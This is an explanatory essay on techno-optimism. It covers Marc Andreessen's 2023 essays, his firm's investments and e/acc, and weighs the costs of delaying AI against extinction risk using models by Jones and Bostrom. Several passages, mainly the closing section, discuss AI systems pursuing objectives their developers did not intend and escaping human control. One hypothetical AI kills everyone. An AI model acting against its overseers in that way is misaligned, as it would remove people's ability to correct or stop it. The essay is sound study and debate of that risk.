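# Techno-optimism on AI risk, regulation and military use

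## Who the techno-optimists are and what they wrote

Techno-optimism is the view that technology is the main source of human progress and that societies should advance it quickly. Techno-optimists argue that companies should build artificial intelligence (AI) and spread it through the economy as fast as they can, under light regulation, because delay does more harm than it prevents. The best-known statements of this position are two 2023 essays by Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist.

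Andreessen was writing against people who fear catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's survival or its future. Such harm could come from loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it, or from misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm. Alignment is the attempt to make a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Some techno-optimists disparagingly call the people who give these warnings "doomers" and those who want AI slowed "decels".

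### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, as a student in Illinois in 1993, and later founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also called a16z because 16 letters separate the first a from the final z in its name. The firm raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and profits if the stakes gain value.

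In January 2026 Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, announced that Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $15 billion, which he put at over 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) gives a preliminary total of $66.1 billion secured by American venture firms for new funds in 2025, of which $15 billion would be about 23%. The largest part of the firm's $15 billion, $6.75 billion, was for "growth" investments in maturing companies. George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, wrote that this fund had reached $8.5 billion by the end of August, and named business AI, defence and robotics among the trends they were following. *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the firm had just raised another $1.1 billion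 for the hardware behind AI, from chips and data centres to robots.

The firm's notable investments, according to the investor database Fundable, include the AI developers OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, along with Anduril and Saronic, which make autonomous military systems. Another $1.18 billion of the January money went to the firm's American Dynamism practice, which backs companies in defence, aerospace, manufacturing and public safety. In *America is Building again*, the practice's page, a16z describes these as companies that see government "as a customer, competitor, or key stakeholder".

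So the firm stands to gain or lose money from the policies its founders recommend. A law that delays new models could cut the value of its AI holdings (or shield the older ones from competitors), and a defence ministry that buys autonomous boats raises the value of a company that builds them. Horowitz is open about the link, and warned of American decline if the firm failed to "push the policies of the country in the right direction". Investors call recommending what one already owns "talking one's book", and the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* gave that habit as the reason for mostly avoiding venture capitalists as guests. Andreessen's unsupported assertions, which are common in both essays, deserve the same scepticism as any interested party's, though his financial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong. He is sceptical of salaried safety experts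 on the same grounds, but concedes that their arguments also need an answer.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

The first essay, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared on a16z's website on 6 June 2023. Fortune (2023) put it at nearly 7,000 words and noted that AI was core to many of the start-ups in which he invests. Andreessen argues that human intelligence improves outcomes in almost every part of life, from school results and income to health and life satisfaction, and that AI can improve them further by augmenting that intelligence. He promises every child an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He attributes public alarm about AI to moral panic, a social contagion of the kind that he says greeted electric lighting, cars and radio. He accepts that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern, and discusses five alleged risks.

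1. AI will kill everyone. He rejects this as a "category error": AI is mathematics and code, without the drives that evolution gave to animals, and so without goals of its own.
2. AI will ruin society with harmful output such as hate speech and misinformation. He rejects this too, on the ground that any system for restricting such output will grow into general censorship, as he believes happened on social media.
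3. AI will take all the jobs. Rejected: new technology has always ended in more jobs at higher wages.
4. AI will bring crippling inequality. Rejected: the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everybody.
5. AI will help bad people do bad things. Accepted. He would meet the danger with existing criminal law and with AI put to defensive use.

He hardly disputes that harmful output does harm, but argues that the remedy would do more. On jobs, he makes an economic argument. A machine lets fewer workers make the same goods, so the goods get cheaper. Buyers spend the money they save on other things, and the industries that make those things hire. Pay also rises, because employers compete for workers who now produce more. In his view, people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, which assumes there is a fixed amount of work to share out. As evidence, he points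 to late 2019, when, after two decades of alarm about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

The difficulty comes with a machine that can do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Andreessen replies that prices would then fall almost to zero, demand would explode and the cycle would repeat. But new demand leads to new hiring only if people remain the better or cheaper choice for some of the work. Earlier machines always left some work of that kind, but a record that ends in 2019 doesn't show whether AI will. In his second essay he adds David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. People would then still have work to sell, but the principle doesn't determine their wage.

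His reply on inequality has a similar gap. Electricity, mobile phones and chatbots did reach a mass market, and their makers had good reason to want that. But people can have access to a product without owning any of the company that makes it. Andreessen's own example is Elon Musk, who sold increasingly cheap cars to more and more people and became the richest man in the world.

The sixth risk, which Andreessen calls the greatest, is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the United States and its allies do not. His remedy is to drive AI into the American economy as fast and as hard as possible. Because he treats the most serious danger as a reason for speed, the essay becomes a programme for action rather than only a reassurance.

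### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Four months later, on 16 October, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, widened the case from AI to technology in general. The text is a long series of short declarations, most of them opening with "We believe", but there is a chain of reasoning under the creed:

- Everything good depends on economic growth, and a society that does not grow falls into internal fighting and decline.
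- Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so technology is the only lasting source.
- Free markets are the best way to organise technology, because prices carry knowledge that no central planner can collect. Technology and markets together form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end.
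- The machine runs on intelligence and energy. AI expands the first, nuclear fission and later fusion the second, and each should feed the other until most goods cost next to nothing.

Andreessen concludes that people should deliberately speed up technological development, and that slowing AI leads to deaths. He argues that most of the gain from technology goes to the public, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces.

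Many economists would accept the second link, at least over the long run, but the case against regulation depends on the third. In the manifesto, Andreessen lists starvation, isolation and pandemics as problems that the Green Revolution, the Internet and vaccines solved. Governments and charitable foundations paid for much of the work behind all three, so these examples are good evidence for the benefits of technology but somewhat weaker evidence for leaving markets to themselves.

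The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. They range from stagnation and central planning to "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle (a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm). The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" instead of notes and references. The list includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, the fictional character John Galt, and the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whose 1909 manifesto Andreessen paraphrases.

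### Where the ideas came from

Three of the "patron saints" Andreessen lists show where his ideas came from. One is Julian Simon, an American economist who argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that growth depends on ideas, not on any particular raw material, and that ideas have no limit in principle. He thought that when one resource runs short, people find another, and that more people means more progress because people produce ideas. Andreessen agrees, and argues that the world population could grow to 50 billion or more.

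Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, a British philosopher and the main source of contemporary accelerationism. Land regards capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society, and wants it intensified until the existing order gives way. His aim is not human welfare, and readers have found in his work an expectation that humanity will dissolve once AI improves enough. Andreessen reverses the phrase's meaning by insisting that the machine "works for us", and he uses "accelerationism" to mean only the deliberate propulsion of technological development.

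Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that came between Land and Andreessen. Its earliest known text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. Many effective altruists give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. The most prominent of the four authors, "Beff Jezos", was identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and his allies want AI developed without restraint, partly because they believe life serves the universe's tendency to use up energy, an idea they draw from thermodynamics. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his social media profile and listed two of the newsletter's authors among his saints. His manifesto leaves out the cosmic purpose, however, and promises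 that people will remain the masters of technology, whereas e/acc wants conscious life to spread, whether human or machine.

### Has been good, will be good

Believing that vaccines and electricity made life better does not commit someone to any view about AI. The philosopher John Danaher's 2022 paper *Techno-Optimism* helps distinguish these beliefs. It defines techno-optimism as the view that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to do so, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Someone who believes only that technology improves things does not meet this definition, since a slightly better world may still be a bad one. In a discussion note on the paper, Königs writes that a techno-optimist in Danaher's sense believes that technology makes the world "not only a better place but also a good place".

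Techno-optimism needs four premises: facts about how things are or will be, values to judge them by, a judgement that the facts are good by those values, and a reason to give technology a key part of the credit. Optimists about the present can take their facts from the record, as writers such as Steven Pinker do with long-run figures on life expectancy, child mortality and poverty. Critics may dispute the figures or the values, but evidence can in principle settle much of the disagreement. Optimism about the future depends on facts that do not yet exist. Danaher considers this the most serious objection to it, and in a sense an unanswerable one. Past innovation came in bursts and often by luck, so extending a smooth trend from it gives a poor forecast. He adds that the objection applies equally to confident pessimists.

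He also grants that material technology is never sufficient by itself, because people can use it for good or ill, and he gives the nuclear bomb as an example. A society needs institutions to select among ideas. It has several, but none selects directly for what is good. Markets select for what is profitable, democracies for what is popular, science for what survives testing, and law for what fits the rules.

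Danaher sorts techno-optimism by strength. The strongest form is the view that the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and that technology alone is enough to bring this about. The weakest is the view that the good may prevail by a narrow margin, with technology as one important cause among others. He judges the strong forms indefensible and defends a modest one, in which people have some power to bring about a good future, and believing this makes them more likely to build the technologies and institutions it requires. He rejects the kind of optimist who "assumes things will get better without human control or input".

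By that measure, the manifesto's optimism is mostly strong. Andreessen predicts an upward spiral that never ends and believes that more technology can solve every material problem, and nobody can support either claim. Yet he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is open and that people are responsible for what it holds, which is close to Danaher's view. That is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's predictions. If the future is open, its direction depends on choices, and public rules are one way societies choose.

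### How fast, and who steers

The people whom the press calls techno-optimists, or who might call themselves that, disagree about AI risk, regulation and military use. Besides e/acc and Andreessen, they include Palantir, an American software company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies. Palantir argued for AI weapons in a 22-point text in April 2026. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, which would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and decentralisation over control. Some AI developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect benefits as large as any that Andreessen describes but accept regulation of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

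| View | How fast? | Who steers? |
|---|---|---|
| e/acc | As fast as possible, without restraint | No one in particular: markets, and competition among many AI systems |
| Andreessen | As fast as possible | Private companies in free markets, with existing law against misuse |
| Palantir | Fast, with weapons a priority | The state together with the companies that equip it |
| d/acc | Fastest where technology protects people | Many separate actors, so that none gains control |
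| Developers who accept regulation | Fast, subject to safety conditions | Companies under public rules |

The second question divides them more than the first. Everyone in the table wants a lot of new technology soon, but someone's optimism about AI doesn't show what they think of a safety law. Wanting fast progress also doesn't imply wanting a small state. Palantir's position depends on a strong state, and Andreessen, who counts "statism" among his enemies, wants the United States to win a technological contest with a rival government.

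### Safety researchers and AI ethicists

Like the optimists, the critics are not a uniform group. Safety researchers study mainly loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and much of their work concerns systems more capable than those now in use. AI ethicists study mainly present harms and questions of fairness, power and responsibility, such as whether a hiring program discriminates or who answers for its mistakes. The two groups often compete for attention, and some ethicists think talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. Andreessen recognises the division, since his first alleged risk is the concern of one group and his second the concern of the other, but in the June essay he also lumps "AI safety expert" and "AI ethicist" together as a single profession of paid doomers. He uses "AI alignment" to mean the effort to police hate speech and misinformation, which can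 mislead, because researchers ordinarily mean the technical problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. That problem is central to worries about losing control, and an argument against censorship does not address it.

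## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

Andreessen objects to slowing AI on moral as well as economic grounds. In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented, had nobody stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder". He doesn't defend this at length, but the declarations around it contain most of an argument:

1. Human welfare comes from economic growth, and lasting growth comes from technology.
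2. The public, and not the inventor, receives nearly all the gain from a new technology.
3. AI can prevent a great many deaths.
4. Anyone who slows AI postpones this, so some people die who would otherwise have lived.
5. Slowing AI does not prevent a comparable number of deaths.
6. Stopping a life-saving technology from existing is morally like killing the people it would have saved.

Andreessen's conclusion that slowing AI is a form of murder depends on premise 5, which he never states. Fortune (2023) noticed the gap a day after the manifesto appeared, and asked about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end". The same article asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That was a good reply in 2023, because most medical AI was specialised programs that a rule for the largest general models would not have affected. The reply is weaker now because scientists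 use general models in their research, so a rule that slows those models would also slow some medical work.

### Growth, and who gets the gains

The history of life expectancy supports Andreessen's claims about technology better than his claims about growth. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' incomes with their life expectancies. Among poor countries, a little more income went with much longer lives, while among rich ones it made hardly any difference. Life expectancy at any given income had also risen since the 1930s. Preston attributed between 75% and 90% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to causes other than countries' own rising incomes. Vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides saved people whose countries were still poor. What a technology does therefore matters more for saving lives than how much it adds to output. An AI system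 that writes better advertisements, for example, could add a lot to output without saving anybody.

Andreessen bases his premise that the public gets nearly all the value of innovation on William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Nordhaus defined Schumpeterian profits as those a firm earns by innovating, beyond the ordinary return on its capital. Using data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. They captured about 7% of the gain at first, and competition then reduced that share by roughly a fifth each year. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

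Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". "Philanthropic" is a generous word, because innovators would have kept the money if competition had allowed it. The estimate is an average over half a century of very different inventions, so it is a poor guide to any single one. It also leaves out harm that never passes through a market, such as pollution. Whether it applies to AI depends largely on how fast rivals can copy a leading model. Developers will keep little if copying takes only months, but they may keep well over 2% if only a few companies can afford the chips and power. The estimate doesn't show how the other 98% is divided, which matters if some of the people who benefit from lower prices have lost their wages.

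If the 2% figure does hold for AI, though, a developer would collect only that share of the benefit, and in a catastrophe it could lose no more than the company is worth, however many people died. Its profits would then be a poor guide to whether it should speed up or slow down. That is a reason to support useful research with public money, and equally a reason for someone other than the developer to examine the risks.

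### What AI has done for medicine

Andreessen wrote that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", among them car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, though friendly fire is not a common cause of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones gave a more sober list of work AI was already doing: protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images. There is now decent evidence on all three.

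AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. By 2022 it had produced structures for about 200 million proteins, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists use these structures to understand diseases and look for places where a drug might bind.

The best evidence on images comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The final results, published in January 2026, covered cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often dangerous. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers set out only to show that AI support was no worse, and they did.

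The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and to design a molecule against it. In a trial of 71 patients reported in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Researchers at Waymo reported the same year that its driverless cars had travelled 56.7 million miles with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places.

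None of these results shows a fall in deaths. MASAI's researchers counted cancers, and Insilico's trial was small and short. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars had not driven far enough for researchers to compare death rates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a similar delay before even much stronger systems reduce deaths, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. There is good evidence that AI can save some lives, but the claim that it could soon prevent most deaths is an extrapolation. The calculations below need to keep these two claims separate.

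### Failing to save and killing

Murder ordinarily means killing someone deliberately and without justification. A legislator who votes for safety tests on new models does not do that. Andreessen's claim requires a much broader definition, under which people are answerable for every death they could have prevented by acting differently. Some philosophers come close to accepting this. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that failing to give to famine relief when you can is as wrong as leaving a child to drown in a pond. But Singer applied the argument to everyone with money to spare. By the same reasoning, an investor who puts a million dollars into a photo-sharing app instead of malaria nets is also partly guilty of murder.

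A better version of Andreessen's point is that a government that blocks a technology is more like someone who holds back a rescue boat from a drowning swimmer than a passer-by who fails to help. Most people would judge someone harshly for holding back the boat, though how harshly would depend on the reason. If the boat had faulty steering and a crowded ferry lay in its path, spending a few minutes checking the steering would be defensible even if the swimmer drowned in the meantime.

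Drug regulators often face this choice. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better safety data. Elsewhere the drug left thousands of children with severe birth defects. Kelsey did not know it would do this, but she thought the evidence was inadequate, and her delay would have been reasonable even if the drug had turned out to be harmless. Other delays have kept good drugs from people who died waiting, but the officials responsible were not murderers unless they knew the delay would kill people and had no reason for it.

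*Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, observed that Andreessen writes of murder when discussing deaths caused by caution but not deaths caused by a lack of oversight. If a statistical death from delay is murder, so is one from haste, and the word favours neither side. Anyone who sees no deep difference between killing and letting die then has to compare how many deaths each would cause. Those who do see a difference will usually think it worse to impose a new danger on others than to be slow in removing an old one, so the distinction that Andreessen sets aside would, if anything, count against him.

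### What a year's delay has to buy

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Let *s* be the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent. A one-year delay then costs 60 million × *s* lives. If the delay also lowers the probability of human extinction by an amount *d*, it saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives on average. The two sides balance when

*d* = (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion) × *s* ≈ 0.73% × *s*.

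The case for speed is strongest if AI would prevent every death, including those from old age (*s* = 1). A year's delay would then result in 60 million preventable deaths, and would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.73 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.27%. If AI would prevent one death in ten (*s* = 0.1), the delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths and break even at 0.073 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,400.

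Whether a year of safety work could achieve that depends partly on the initial risk, which is sharply disputed. When *s* = 1, someone who puts the risk at 10% needs the year to remove about a fourteenth of it. For someone who puts it at 0.5%, even removing all of the risk wouldn't justify the delay at the same value of *s*.

If delaying AI by a year pushes back the whole timetable, every later improvement arrives a year late, and over time the losses add up to a full year of the eventual benefit. This is true even if slow clinical trials mean that AI would save few people in its first year. Delay does less harm only where something other than AI, such as the trials themselves or the money to run them, holds up a treatment.

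The break-even point also depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Needed fall in extinction risk, *s* = 1 | Needed fall, *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 0.73 points | 0.073 points |
| Their years of life, if a rescue adds 10 years | 0.18 points | 0.018 points |
| Lives, with ten future people for each person now alive | 0.067 points | 0.0067 points |

The middle row reflects that most people who die in a given year are old. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person alive. If AI gives each person it rescues another ten years, the delay loses 600 million years of life, while extinction would lose 328 billion. But if AI would let everybody live for centuries, someone who dies because of the delay would lose as much as someone killed by extinction, and the answer goes back to 0.73.

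The last row adds ten future people for each living one, a modest assumption for a species that might last many thousands of years. Even this makes the required fall in risk eleven times smaller. Extinction would prevent all the future people from living, whereas a delay would do them little harm because they would be born into a world that had AI anyway.

All of this assumes that the delay makes AI safer. If developers do nothing about safety during the year, *d* is zero and the lives are lost without any reduction in risk. If the work moves to more careless developers in the meantime, as some people fear would happen if one country slowed down alone, *d* is negative and the delay both loses lives and increases the danger. Andreessen is right that a delay does real harm, and anyone who proposes one should be able to explain how it would reduce the danger.

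### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The break-even calculation counts every life equally and leaves out AI's other possible effects. Jones built a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simple version, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* during that time, reaching *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), while humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones then finds the *T* that maximizes expected welfare, counting the welfare of the dead as zero.

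The solution is to keep the AI running until

*v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ *δ*.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Judging by what they pay to avoid small risks of death, Americans value a year of life at around $250,000. They consume around $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. When it reaches *g* ÷ *δ*, more growth is no longer worth the danger.

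How quickly *v* rises depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When *γ* is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it.

Jones tries a growth rate of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so that *g* ÷ *δ* is 10. With *γ* = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. With *γ* = 3, the total risk falls to 2%. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g* ÷ *δ* is only 5, which is below today's 6, and society should not run the AI at all, even with *γ* = 1. Jones says the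 1% and 2% are "completely made up". Since doubling an invented number changes the answer from 40 years to none, a government can't use the model to decide what to do, though the model does show which disagreements matter.

In the second version, using AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. If society survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

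| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk, because people are already most of the way to the ceiling on the value of consumption. Jones finds the near-logarithmic results unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a *γ* above 1. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life, which Jones says comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both affect how long people live.

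In the manifesto, Andreessen promises physical goods as cheap as pencils. Under Jones's more cautious assumptions, that kind of abundance is a weak reason to risk extinction, while medical progress is a strong one. But the columns with high acceptable risks assume that AI doubles the human lifespan, and no medical result so far is on that scale.

Giving more weight to the future makes the results diverge further. When Jones discounts the future less, with *γ* = 3, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption drops from 2.6% to 0.9%, because extinction now counts as a greater loss. Including the fall in the death rate raises the acceptable risk to 91%. A simpler example helps explain this increase. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long each of them lives. This doubles the total years of life in the future, so someone who cares only about that total would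 accept a risk of up to 50% to get it.

Such a large gamble makes sense only if the choice is between AI now and AI never. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but his model doesn't include that option. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses for safety work and growth from sources other than AI, and both weaken the case for accepting high risks. A correction to the code in August 2025 revealed more cases in which a temporary pause is best. Jones also notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider the chance of extinction much worse and would set lower limits on acceptable risk.

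Society can also spend money on AI safety without halting development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same willingness to pay for small reductions in the risk of death. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income each year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Such spending would reduce the risk without the lost year that worries Andreessen, but he doesn't consider it in the manifesto.

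### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom has made the most careful case that slowing AI leads to more deaths. He did much to establish extinction from AI as a subject of study, and he still takes the danger seriously. In his 2026 paper, he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves radically.

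In his simplest calculation, the average person alive today would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is 33%.

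Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. His next model weighs the yearly fall in risk against the deaths that occur during the wait. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. The best delays are longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress soon lowers the risk and very slow progress lowers it too little to justify a long wait. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens many of these delays.

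These delays are too short because the model overstates near-term deaths. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. In a world of 8.2 billion that would mean 205 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people die old, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Using the actual death rate of about 0.73% in the same equations lengthens the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to almost twelve years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still a matter of years. Mortality is therefore a much weaker reason for an early launch than the paper suggests, though this still isn't an argument for stopping altogether.

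*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides development into two stages, before and after developers have a system they could launch. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can test the actual system. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. He adds that a medical breakthrough from another source, including more limited AI, would make longer delays worthwhile, because more people alive today could live to see a safer launch.

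The best launch date also differs from person to person, because old or sick people have less time to wait and poor people have more to gain. Jones likewise found that the gamble looks better at low incomes, where extra consumption is worth more. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as starting too early or becoming a permanent ban, and he warns that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

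In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds that disclaimer too convenient. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly the length and quality of their lives, when many of them also care about what happens to humanity after they die. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent, building superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he grants that requiring everyone's would amount to a ban. This objection is harder to answer than the others because it would stand even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right.

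Bostrom drew the opposite lesson in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that every year of delay in developing advanced technology forgoes a vast number of happy lives that a civilisation spread across the reachable universe could support. But those lives depend on humanity surviving. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. The 2003 and 2026 papers don't contradict each other, since the earlier one counts everybody who might ever live and the later one only people alive now. Someone who cares about both groups will favour a delay somewhere between short and very long.

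Governments don't have to settle that question before acting. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that an argument resting on the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which no democratic government could ask for. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which officials already apply to roads and medicines, is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

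### The argument from physics

Effective accelerationists also argue for speed from physics, without counting lives. Their argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics, by which energy spreads out and becomes less useful over time. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England showed that the more heat a process gives off, the harder it is to reverse. He later suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, may tend to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it and giving it off as heat, as living things are. Verdon and his co-authors extend the idea to civilisations. They argue that intelligence finds new sources of energy, that markets and technology put them to use, and that AI would do both better. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), they say they aim to follow the "will of the universe", which they take to favour larger and smarter civilisations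 that use more energy.

The physics does not support this conclusion. England's result sets the minimum heat that an irreversible change must release, but it does not imply that matter will always settle into the arrangement that releases the most. A forest fire releases in a day the energy that trees took decades to store, but this is not evidence that nature tends toward more fires. The second law also does not imply that intelligence in particular will spread.

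Even if the universe did tend to produce ever greater intelligence, that would not make the spread of intelligence good. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what happens cannot establish what ought to happen unless someone adds a value. Cancers tend to grow and bodies tend to age, yet Andreessen wants AI to fight both. If greater intelligence is inevitable, a movement to promote it is unnecessary, and if people can slow the process, they need a reason other than physics for choosing not to.

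E/acc also holds that consciousness should survive and spread. That value doesn't come from thermodynamics, and it can conflict with using as much energy as possible. An AI that killed everyone and covered the Earth with power stations might give off more heat than humanity ever will, whether or not it was conscious.

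## The claim that AI cannot turn against people

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it would remove. Andreessen thinks there is no danger of an AI system acting against people of its own accord. If he is right, safety work aimed at that danger saves nobody. In his June 2023 essay on a16z's website, he argues that a machine has no goals because it isn't alive and never had to compete for survival. He also argues that the fear of AI is unscientific because the people who hold it haven't said what observation would prove them wrong.

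### Goals without life

Andreessen considers it a category error to talk of a machine deciding to kill people. A category error gives a thing a property that things of its kind can't have, as in asking what the number seven weighs. His reason is that AI is only code that people build, own and control, and he says it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". A few weeks later he still called AI just a "technical development", though possibly the most powerful one ever (Fortune, 2023).

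Some of this is right, because fear of death and the desire for status are evolutionary adaptations, and intelligence alone is no reason to expect them in software. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same point in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). But this argument rules out only the motives that an animal or a conqueror would have.

The rest of Andreessen's argument depends on the word "want". A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it protects its king, and if its opponent blocks one line of attack it finds another. Computer scientists would say that it has an objective, meaning that it picks actions by their expected effect on some outcome. A toaster has no objective, so if its lever jams, it doesn't look for another way to heat the bread. If Andreessen defines wanting as something only living things can do, then AI wants nothing, but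 that definition doesn't limit what a machine will do.

Andreessen also says that people control AI, which is the point in dispute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered him point by point in June 2023. Patel accepted much of the essay, including the view that people exaggerate the risks from misinformation and inequality, but he disagreed about control. He pointed out that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, and their intentions did not prevent it. He added that AI may become more powerful than any human being, which Andreessen can hardly deny given how much he expects from it. People sometimes fail to control things they own and operate, and those failures matter more as the things become more powerful.

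### Why an objective can be enough

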